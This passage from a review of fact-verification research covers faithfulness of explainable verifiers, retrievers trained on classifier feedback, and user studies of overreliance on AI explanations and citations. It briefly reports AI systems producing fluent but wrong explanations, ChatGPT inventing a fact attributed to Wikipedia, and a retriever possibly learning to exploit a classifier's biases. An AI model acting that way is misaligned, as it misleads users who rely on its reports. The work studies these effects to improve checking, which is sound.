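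Agreement between the phrase verdicts and the final verdict is a weak test of faithfulness. Without the logical rule in training, agreement fell to 54% but the final verdicts stayed just as accurate (81%), so the network can evidently reach them without sensible phrase verdicts. Another version still had 97% agreement even though it gave every phrase in a claim the same verdict, which is useless for locating an error. The system also uses the current final verdict to compute the phrase verdicts, and updates the two in turn until they settle, so they may agree because the phrase verdicts follow the final one.

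The phrase verdicts can still help readers check a claim. On 100 refuted claims, LOREN identified which phrases were wrong with a precision of 75.8% and a recall of 75.9%. The combined phrase verdicts were right for 79.7% of the development set, so reporting them as the final verdict would have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points and made the last step as easy to check as ProoFVer's.

### Training the search on the verdict

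Another approach leaves the classifier alone and trains the retriever to find sentences the classifier can use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Relevance to Utility*, call theirs the feedback-based evidence retriever, or FER. It first finds 25 candidate sentences for a claim and then selects from them. Part of its training loss comes from a classifier that stays fixed:

utility loss = P(correct verdict | gold evidence) − P(correct verdict | retrieved evidence)

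If the classifier gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 with the gold evidence and 0.6 with FER's sentences, the first part of the loss is 0.3. A second part trains FER to select the gold sentences themselves.

On FEVER's test set, FER's evidence had an F1 score of 78.8, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier system with a test result. The gain came from higher precision, as recall was lower than that of several older systems. FER's shorter lists of evidence should suit human readers, but using them in place of the original evidence raised the accuracy of five classifiers by only 0.5 to 2.4 points.

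Because the classifier is fixed, it can't learn a code from the retriever, but the retriever could still learn to exploit the classifier's existing biases. Like an ordinary pipeline, FER guarantees that the classifier receives only the retrieved sentences, but not that it uses them.

*Read it Twice* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes ReRead, which uses the two removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as training goals for its retriever. The retriever also learns from human evidence labels, and the classifier then trains again on the retrieved sentences. Hu and colleagues tested ReRead only on CHEF, a Chinese dataset of real claims. Its F1 score was 70.9, compared with 66.8 for the best earlier system and 79.0 for a classifier given the gold evidence. Without the two removal goals, ReRead scored 68.2.

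These goals encourage faithfulness but can't guarantee it. Hsia and colleagues manipulated removal scores, which is a reason for caution when a system trains on such scores directly. ReRead's reported results measure accuracy and evidence quality, but not whether the final classifier depends on the evidence.

When a model is trained to select evidence and give a verdict together, information from unselected evidence can also affect the verdict. *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning* (Si, Zhu and Zhou, 2022) represents the sentences and table cells in FEVEROUS as a connected graph, in which they exchange information before the system selects its rationale. The internal representation of a selected sentence may therefore contain information from evidence that the user never sees. A learned mask reduces this exchange, but its values lie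 between 0 and 1, so it doesn't have to block anything completely.

### Choosing the source before writing

A model that writes whole answers can also choose a source passage first and then be given only that passage when it writes the sentence citing it. GopherCite instead writes its answer before choosing a quotation.

The other passages can't supply the wording of the sentence if the program removes them from the input, but they can if it only asks the model to name a passage first. In either case, the model can still write from memory, and it may have chosen the passage to fit an answer it already had. Choosing the passage first therefore rules out a citation that a later search added, but not post-rationalization.

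### The cost in accuracy

On FEVER, these restrictions reduce performance surprisingly little. The first three rows of the table leave out "not enough information" claims, while the last two cover the full test set and give the FEVER score in brackets.

| Restricted system | Correct verdicts | Ordinary system | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One selected sentence, no evidence labels | 90.1% | BERT with the whole page | 90.2% |
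| Holvoet's selector, 10% of words | 84% | BERT with the whole input | 92% |
| Holvoet's selector, 20% of words | 89% | BERT with the whole input | 92% |
| ProoFVer | 79.5% (76.8) | DeBERTa with the same retriever | 79.2% (76.8) |
| LOREN | 76.4% (72.9) | KGAT with the same retriever and language model | 74.1% (70.4) |

LOREN fits only loosely among the restricted systems because its network also receives all the evidence. When Krishna and colleagues published ProoFVer, it had the highest verdict accuracy on the FEVER leaderboard and the second-highest FEVER score. These results are no longer current. Work on retrievers in 2023 shifted the focus from the verdict to the search for evidence, and Holvoet's 2025 thesis returned to the question of whether selected text explains anything.

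A less obvious limitation of ProoFVer is the training data it needs. To build the proofs, Krishna and colleagues used records of how FEVER's annotators had altered each claim, and real claims have no such records. Without them, accuracy on the development set fell from 80.2% to 58.3%. A classifier that predicted the alterations recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it needed tens of thousands of labelled examples. This kind of logic also can't express date ranges or calculations from tables.

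FEVER may be an unusually easy case for selecting a single sentence, because each page in the version that Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych used has evidence for or against the claim, but not both. They also tried their method on film reviews, which often mix praise and criticism. Without evidence labels, it classified 60.6% of the reviews correctly, compared with 90.1% for ordinary BERT. With labels, it reached 85.8%. Web searches often return pages on both sides of a claim, so relying on one sentence could reduce accuracy much more there than on FEVER.

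## Which kind of support helps people catch wrong predictions

A user can accept a wrong verdict even when the system shows good evidence. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give people some wrong predictions and see which ones they catch.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

*Overreliance* means accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, rejecting a prediction that is right, is *underreliance*.

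Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 20 are wrong. One user accepts all of them. Another catches 10 of the wrong ones but also rejects 10 that are right. Both users end up right 80 times, although the first caught nothing. In general:

accuracy = (1 − w) · a + w · c

Here w is the share of predictions that are wrong, a is the share of right predictions the user accepts, and c is the share of wrong predictions the user catches. When w is small, c has little effect on overall accuracy. Support that makes people more willing to accept every prediction raises a and lowers c, and overall accuracy may stay the same or improve.

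Measuring how people do without support also helps, because they get some hard questions wrong anyway. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, therefore count overreliance only when people do worse with an AI assistant than without it on the items the assistant got wrong.

Fok and Weld (2023) object to judging reliance by how each case turns out in *In Search of Verifiability*. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is expected to do better than the person. For example, an unsure person who is right 60% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. This standard is fairer to the user, but someone choosing between kinds of support still needs to know how many wrong predictions people accept with each.

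### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the prediction. Their main example is an AI that judges whether a maze has a way out. If the AI only answers "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The person doesn't need to know how the AI found the path, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision.

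For Fok and Weld, the goal is *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They list 29 tasks from earlier studies. The team achieved this goal in all five tasks where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a test result, because Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already published, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

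They also claim that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. A program that predicts reoffending can highlight a defendant's age, but nobody can check the prediction from that, and the outcome depends partly on things no record contains. In another example, a program wrongly labels a film review as positive. It highlights the review's praise for the special effects, which makes the label look reasonable even though the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible.

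Evidence is especially useful for checking short factual answers if the source is trustworthy. A reader who wants to know where Albert Einstein was born needs only the sentence that names Ulm. Showing evidence should therefore help with fact-checking, although a passage that fails to support a claim doesn't prove that the claim is false.

### Passages against explanations

If Fok and Weld are right, people should catch more errors with source passages than with a fluent explanation they can't check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge 20 claims each, half of them false. They came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool others, and each took at least two sentences of evidence to verify.

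Some participants saw only the claims. Others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, or a short text in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave and explained its verdict. ChatGPT had the same ten paragraphs as input, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

Overall, participants were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took an average of 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 with the passages. The table splits each group's accuracy by whether ChatGPT's explanation of the claim was right, including for groups that did not see the explanation.

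| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who read nothing, and worse than chance. People who read the passages avoided this harm, but their accuracy of 54% was only slightly better than the 49% for people with no evidence. These claims may have been harder. The search also missed at least one necessary sentence for 18.5% of all the claims, and participants did worse on those.

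Compared with the passages, the explanation gained 8 points when it was right and lost 19 when it was wrong. From these figures one can derive how often explanations must be right, p, to give the same overall accuracy as passages:

0.08 · p = 0.19 · (1 − p), so p = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 0.70

When the model is right more than about 70% of the time, explanations lead to higher overall accuracy, provided people keep behaving the same way. As models become more accurate than GPT-3.5, explanations will therefore look better and better by this measure, even if users still accept most of the remaining mistakes.

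One weakness of this comparison is that the explanation included ChatGPT's verdict, while people who had only the passages saw no verdict to over-rely on.

### Checking answers against a document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by showing every participant an AI's answers. The 162 participants, 54 in each group, checked details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The AI gave five answers per article, on points such as the study's location and its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

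One group had the full article as a PDF, another had the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked closest to the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
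| Right answers accepted (derived) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Someone who saw only the first two rows might reasonably choose the explanation, because it took just over half as long.

The last two rows are derived from the published averages. Accuracy counts the right answers that people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected, while acceptance counts the right and wrong answers they accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers:

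accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 · c − 0.3 · (1 − c)

c = ½ · [1 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.3]

Full article: ½ · [1 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.3] ≈ 0.74

Three passages: ½ · [1 + (0.831 − 0.647) / 0.3] ≈ 0.81

AI explanation: ½ · [1 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.3] ≈ 0.40

These shares are approximate because the 30% is an average and Irons and colleagues excluded some responses, but they agree with the paper's own chart and statistical tests for the wrong answers. The explanation group did significantly worse than the full-article group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and the passages group, by 1.78. The paper reports no such test between the article and passages groups, so the gap between 74% and 81% could be due to chance.

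We can also use the derived shares to estimate what would remain in a dataset after people checked it. Out of 100 answers, the explanation group would accept about 87, including 18 wrong ones. The passage group would accept about 65, including 6 wrong ones, but would also reject 11 correct answers. The full-article group would accept about 72, including 8 wrong ones, and reject 6 correct answers. Whether the passages are worth the extra rejections of correct answers depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

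Explanations may have done worse in this study than they would have if the language model had been asked to check the answers. The researchers prompted it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so trusting the explanation was fairly sensible. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead of justifying it, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model that followed the prompt more consistently might have misled people even more often.

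The errors were artificial too. The AI had made no mistakes on these articles, so the researchers prompted it to give plausible wrong answers. One answer placed a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland. A reader with the article can catch that at once, but real mistakes may be subtler. People may also be less watchful when far fewer than 30% of the answers are wrong.

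### Answers that summarise several passages

Some of the answers were short facts, such as the location. Others summarised or listed information from several parts of the article, such as the threats to an animal or the recommended actions. Irons and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between the groups on the short answers. On the longer ones, the explanation group was significantly less accurate than the full-article group and accepted far more of the answers. The passage group was also less accurate than the full-article group, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons.

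Three paragraphs may not contain everything in a summary, so a reader who finds only two of an answer's three threats in them can't tell whether the third is invented or the search missed it. Irons and colleagues suggest that people in this position tended to reject the answer, which would fit the passage group's low acceptance rate, and that people with explanations may have accepted an answer because checking it was hard. Both suggestions are guesses from an analysis the researchers call exploratory.

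Fok and Weld's maze example has a similar difficulty. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, drawing the shortest path to one exit doesn't let anyone check the answer, because another exit might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that an explanation would help if it showed the shortest path to each exit. In fact-checking, the equivalent is a complete set of evidence, which the FEVER score also requires.

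An incomplete set of passages can also lead people to accept a false claim. One participant in Si and colleagues' study accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, even though they found only a couple of tours in the passages.

### Quotations without a verdict

An explanation usually combines a verdict, an argument for it and some evidence. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested these parts separately. Participants judged sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An assistant built on Gemini 1.5 Pro searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. All participants, including those in the unassisted group, could do their own research online.

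The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdicts were right for 60.5% of them. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output or none.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
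| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (derived) |

The last figure follows from the others in its row: (0.698 − 0.605 × 0.86) / 0.395 ≈ 0.45. The paper confirms that this group did significantly worse than the unassisted group when the assistant was wrong.

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They raised accuracy when the model's verdict was right and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Search results alone made no significant difference, so the selected quotations seem to have mattered.

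Showing only the verdict or only the reasoning did not significantly increase overreliance, but showing the verdict with either the reasoning or a confidence score did. The verdict alone is therefore less likely to explain the harm in Si and colleagues' experiment, though some of Jain and colleagues' results were close to the threshold for significance. A bonus for accurate answers did not prevent overreliance.

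These results support Fok and Weld's argument, but evidence wasn't enough for complementary performance, since people who judged every sentence with the AI's help were still less accurate than the AI alone. The researchers then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of people who saw quotations when it was low. This combination was right for 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

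Quotations also helped less once people had practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer improved it significantly. Showing people the full output with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Perhaps people with practice could find equally good evidence themselves.

### Arguments for and against

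A *contrastive explanation* gives the case for and against a claim and leaves the reader to choose. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the ordinary explanation was right. In neither case was it significantly better than showing readers the passages.

A language model's argument for a false claim can contain an invented fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins. He ranks fifth, and ChatGPT's argument against the claim gave the right number. Its argument for the claim repeated "third" as though Wikipedia had reported it, and some participants believed it.

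The most common reason participants gave for their decisions was that one argument seemed stronger (41.8% of reasons). Another 26.9% of reasons were that both arguments pointed to the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong side. Readers would see this clue less often with a model that argues better.

Jain and colleagues similarly showed people two complete outputs from their assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This avoided overreliance but did not help when the assistant's own verdict was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, significantly below the 73.3% for search results with quotations. People also had a lot to read, and the researchers suspect that some ignored the outputs.

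Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a wider range of questions. On questions where the model had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. So people mostly adopted correct suggestions and did not get much better at catching wrong ones.

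These experiments tested arguments that a model wrote on request. A search can find real passages for and against a claim, which a reader can check against their sources. Jain and colleagues' assistant looked for contradicting evidence as well as support, so some of its lists of quotations may have contained both. But the paper doesn't report the effect of those lists separately, so whether real passages on both sides help people catch more errors is largely untested.

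### Explanations alongside the evidence

Si and colleagues tested a compromise, showing participants an explanation together with its sources. Participants' accuracy was 87% when the explanation was right and 43% when it was wrong. Neither figure differed significantly from the result with the explanation alone. Participants took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation no longer saved time.

Still, the passages changed how people caught mistakes. When people saw only a wrong explanation but reached the right answer, they had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. When people also saw the passages, they mostly relied on them (63.5% of their reasons), so they could catch an explanation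 that was internally consistent but wrong.

A more recent experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), had a better result for combining explanations with evidence. It tested explanations of an AI's fact-checking verdicts when people could also open two passages of evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the study, the explanations did not increase overreliance, and people often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The results may differ partly because the comparison group in this study also had the verdict and the evidence, whereas Si and colleagues' passage group had no verdict. An explanation may do less harm when readers would see the verdict anyway and can check the evidence.

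None of these experiments shows how well professional fact-checkers would do. Si, Irons, Jain, Xu and their colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025) recruited 103 professional journalists for *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, but asked them to rate the quality of explanations, not look for wrong verdicts. Journalists could rate a wrong explanation highly if it convinced them.

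Si and colleagues suggest showing readers an explanation when it is likely to be right and the original passages when the explanation is likely to be wrong. This requires a reliable estimate of when the model is wrong. Jain and colleagues got one for their assistant by running it 50 times on each sentence and measuring how often its verdicts agreed. Xu and colleagues had no such estimate, because GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. With a model like that, a program that chose the support by confidence would often show the explanation when the reader most needed the passages.

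## Whether people open the evidence, and what its presence does to trust

Passages can help people catch errors only if people read them. Most of the experiments in the last section showed the passages on screen, but chatbots often put them behind links, and a link can influence a reader who never opens it.

### Links that most people never open

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of links and explanations separately. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of these answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, some with a short explanation, some with three links, and some with both. Participants could open the links, which led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but the researchers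 asked them not to search the web themselves.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Links | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, while links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When people had both, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as with neither.

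The high rates in the bottom row are partly due to the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the rates.

Participants opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the tasks that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, while 45 did so in all four tasks with links. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they had left the links unopened. In tasks without links, the figure was 19.5%. Since people opened a link in a quarter of the tasks where Theta was wrong, the total gain from links can be split in two:

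tasks with an opened link: 0.25 · (37.0 − 19.5) = 4.4 points

tasks with unopened links: 0.75 · (24.2 − 19.5) = 3.5 points

So nearly half of the gain came from tasks in which the participant opened nothing. This is only a rough guide to the cause, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. *Show me the evidence* mentions the possibility that the presence of sources makes people think more carefully.

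When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. They had up to three web pages to look through, and some may not have found the relevant fact.

Links also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' average confidence in their own answers was 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them. Some said links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking them. The absence of links is a useful warning only if a chatbot leaves them out when it has no good source.

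Some errors were visible without a click. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants gave the right answer 30.3% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% if it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

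### Evidence in the same window

People opened far more of the evidence in *Show me the evidence*. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that revealed evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The third group instead saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

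Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The gap between this and the click rates for Theta's links is larger than it looks, because the 64% counts only people who opened every document. The closest figure from Kim and colleagues is 15% (45 people), the share who opened at least one link in every task that had links.

Placement probably explains much of the difference, since revealing a box takes less effort than opening a web page and finding the relevant part. The explanations also referred to the documents by number, which may have encouraged people to open them, but this can't be the main reason because the group without explanations opened the most documents.

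The tasks also differed, as Kim and colleagues' participants answered trivia questions, while these participants imagined they were releasing assessments of whether claims were true. Fact-checking may have seemed more important, although *Show me the evidence* cites an earlier experiment in which only about 7% of people clicked links even for health questions. The instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants also had to mark which information they had used after each decision, and seeing evidence among the options may have reminded them to look at it.

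In early trials, the researchers asked people to judge whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit and changed the choice to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". People then still opened most of the evidence, which suggests that they wanted to read it.

| | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
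|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Across the groups, people used 35.7% of the wrong predictions. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used predictions, right or wrong, so the group that opened the most evidence was not significantly better at avoiding the wrong ones. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people who read them may have learned enough without opening both. Opening the second document may also have rarely changed anyone's mind.

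The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had access to it. A group with verdicts but no documents might have relied on wrong predictions more often, or just as often. For the same reason, the finding that explanations did not increase overreliance applies only when people can easily check the evidence.

The 35.7% is also hard to compare with the error rates in other experiments, because choosing "Do more research" let people avoid a wrong prediction without knowing that it was wrong. They also declined to use about 27% of the right predictions. A person can open a document without reading it, so the opening rates may overstate how often people read the documents.

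### When people read the evidence and still defer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied people who had to assess the evidence. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first without help. For each question, they then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a system that retrieves text from medical guidelines and a textbook. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and finally kept or changed their own.

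The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | Physician marked at least one passage as supporting CORA | Physician marked none as supporting CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
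| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA's answer was wrong but seemed to be supported, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a displayed source can replace the scrutiny it is supposed to make possible.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The bottom row contains only 48 decisions. The researchers didn't control whether the passages supported CORA's answer. Physicians rated the support themselves after seeing the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated the passages more generously. Every physician also saw citations, so the study can't show whether they would have deferred less without them.

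These physicians also had to rate every passage before they could continue, so they probably examined the sources. In the 15 cases, they may have misjudged the evidence rather than skipped it, and making the evidence easier to open wouldn't solve that problem.

Relying on passages that seemed supportive was also sensible on average. In the decisions the table covers, physicians who found support gained 93 right answers and lost 15, while those who found none gained 17 and lost 2. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found support and 65.8% when they did not. Perceived support is therefore a good sign that an answer is right, but people who rely on it will miss wrong answers that look well supported.

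Chanda and colleagues assume that no passage could truly have supported a wrong answer. But each question asked for the single best answer, so a passage could correctly state that a drug treats a rash even though another listed drug is the better choice. A physician who marked that passage as supporting the first drug would have read it correctly and still ended up with the wrong answer.

They propose an experiment that could separate these explanations. It would pair right and wrong recommendations with passages that support them, merely match their topic, or contradict them, and would include some recommendations with no passage. If people followed wrong recommendations just as often when the passage only matched the topic, that would be much stronger evidence that people can accept apparent support without checking it.

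### Trust can change without any checking

Many studies ask people how much they trust an answer, which is easier to measure than whether they check it. Trust can rise for poor reasons. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted answers more when they had citations, even when the citations were chosen at random.

Showing sources had a weaker effect in *When Should I Trust This?*, an experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026). Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, some had a confidence rating, and others had neither. Participants trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. Once they learned whether the answer was right,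 the indicators no longer made a significant difference to trust.

Participants could not open the icons, so they had nothing to check. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. One wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day, while the right answer was to let the soil dry out between waterings.

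Trust can also fall without changing what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers at NASA edit AI-written texts about four papers on Mars missions. In one task, participants used a chatbot whose citations opened the matching text from the papers. In the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits answers and papers into separate claims. It shows which claims in an answer have matching evidence, which have none, and which claims in the papers the answer left out.

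Participants' trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the AI-written text people left unchanged, ignoring minor words such as "the". For example, replacing 25 of 100 words would give a score of 0.75. The average score was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which is not a significant difference.

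This measure counts how many words people changed, not whether they corrected errors. Someone who fixed one false number would have almost the same score as someone who fixed nothing. Still, the result is a reason not to treat lower trust as proof of more careful work. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable (4.48 compared with 5.05). They had about 20 minutes per task, and the researchers suggest that learning the interface may have left them less time to edit.

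### Checking in everyday use

People report checking chatbots fairly often. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. Their most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources.

This seems to conflict with the finding that 61% of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. Both results could be right, because someone who checks a few important answers a year would count as a person who verifies. Participants in an experiment also have less reason to care about the answer. But people may exaggerate how often they check, and a survey can't detect that.

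In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what people wrote in real conversations with chatbots, using 368,644 answers that contained something checkable and had received a user reply. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address, while 31.9% appealed to outside authority with words such as "research" or "experts". A small manual check suggested that about a third of those appeals were false matches, which would lower the share to about 21%.

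The share of answers with web addresses is less certain, because the published records may be missing links that users saw. For Perplexity, a search engine built around cited sources, 39.8% of the answers that appeared to cite something had no source in the records. Biswas and Lin therefore treat their figures as describing the records, not what users saw.

Users visibly questioned 28.7% of the answers, by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing what the chatbot had written. This isn't the share of answers that people checked. Asking "Are you sure?" would count as checking, even though the reply would come from the same chatbot. The records also don't include clicks or outside searches, so a user who opened a source, found that it supported the answer and moved on would count as accepting the answer.

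The questioning was concentrated in a small share of the conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Clicks were similarly concentrated in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where most people never opened a link and some always did. An average click rate can therefore hide the difference between users who regularly open the evidence and those who never do.

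### Choosing what to display

Putting passages in the same window as the answer seems the most promising way to get people to open them, given the large gap in opening rates. But none of these experiments compared boxes and links on the same task, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from placement. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who tended to prefer sources that expanded within the conversation to ones that opened in a pop-up.

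Short excerpts should reduce the effort further. Those interviewees liked seeing which part of a source the chatbot had used, and in Jain and colleagues' experiment, search results improved accuracy only when they came with selected quotations. The evidence for highlighting words within a longer passage is weaker. Chanda and colleagues highlighted relevant sentences for every physician, so their study can't show whether highlighting helped. They chose the highlights with a program that had no access to CORA's answer and so couldn't select sentences to favor it, which is a precaution worth copying.

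Naming the source may help readers judge a document. *Show me the evidence* left out the names to avoid bias, and participants found it difficult to trust the documents fully without them. They tried to guess how reliable each document was from its format and language, and most often from its use of statistics. This is a poor substitute, since anyone can put numbers in a false article. Even with a name, readers may trust an unreliable source, as Ge and colleagues' annotators often did. None of the experiments in this section tested whether showing a date helps, so the case for dates rests on examples such as the outdated article about peaches.

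Showing the evidence *before* the verdict might encourage people to form their own view, but none of the experiments in this section tried that order. The closest result is that quotations without a verdict helped Jain and colleagues' participants. *Show me the evidence* also describes "cognitive forcing", in which people must make their own prediction before they see the AI's. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Committing to an answer first may help, but it doesn't prevent people from deferring to a wrong one.

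Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that warn when a search found little, or that show whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject. The warning seems fairly safe. Labeling passages as proof would require a stricter judge than GPT-4o was in Thakur and colleagues' study. Otherwise, the labels could make the problem worse by marking merely relevant passages as proof.

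According to *Show me the evidence*, recent work with professional fact-checkers suggests that they need to understand how an AI reached its prediction. None of these displays shows that. A passage with a name, a date and a highlighted sentence helps them check the claim, but it doesn't show whether the system used that passage. A tool could let fact-checkers remove a passage and run the prediction again, although this would have the same limitations as other removal tests.
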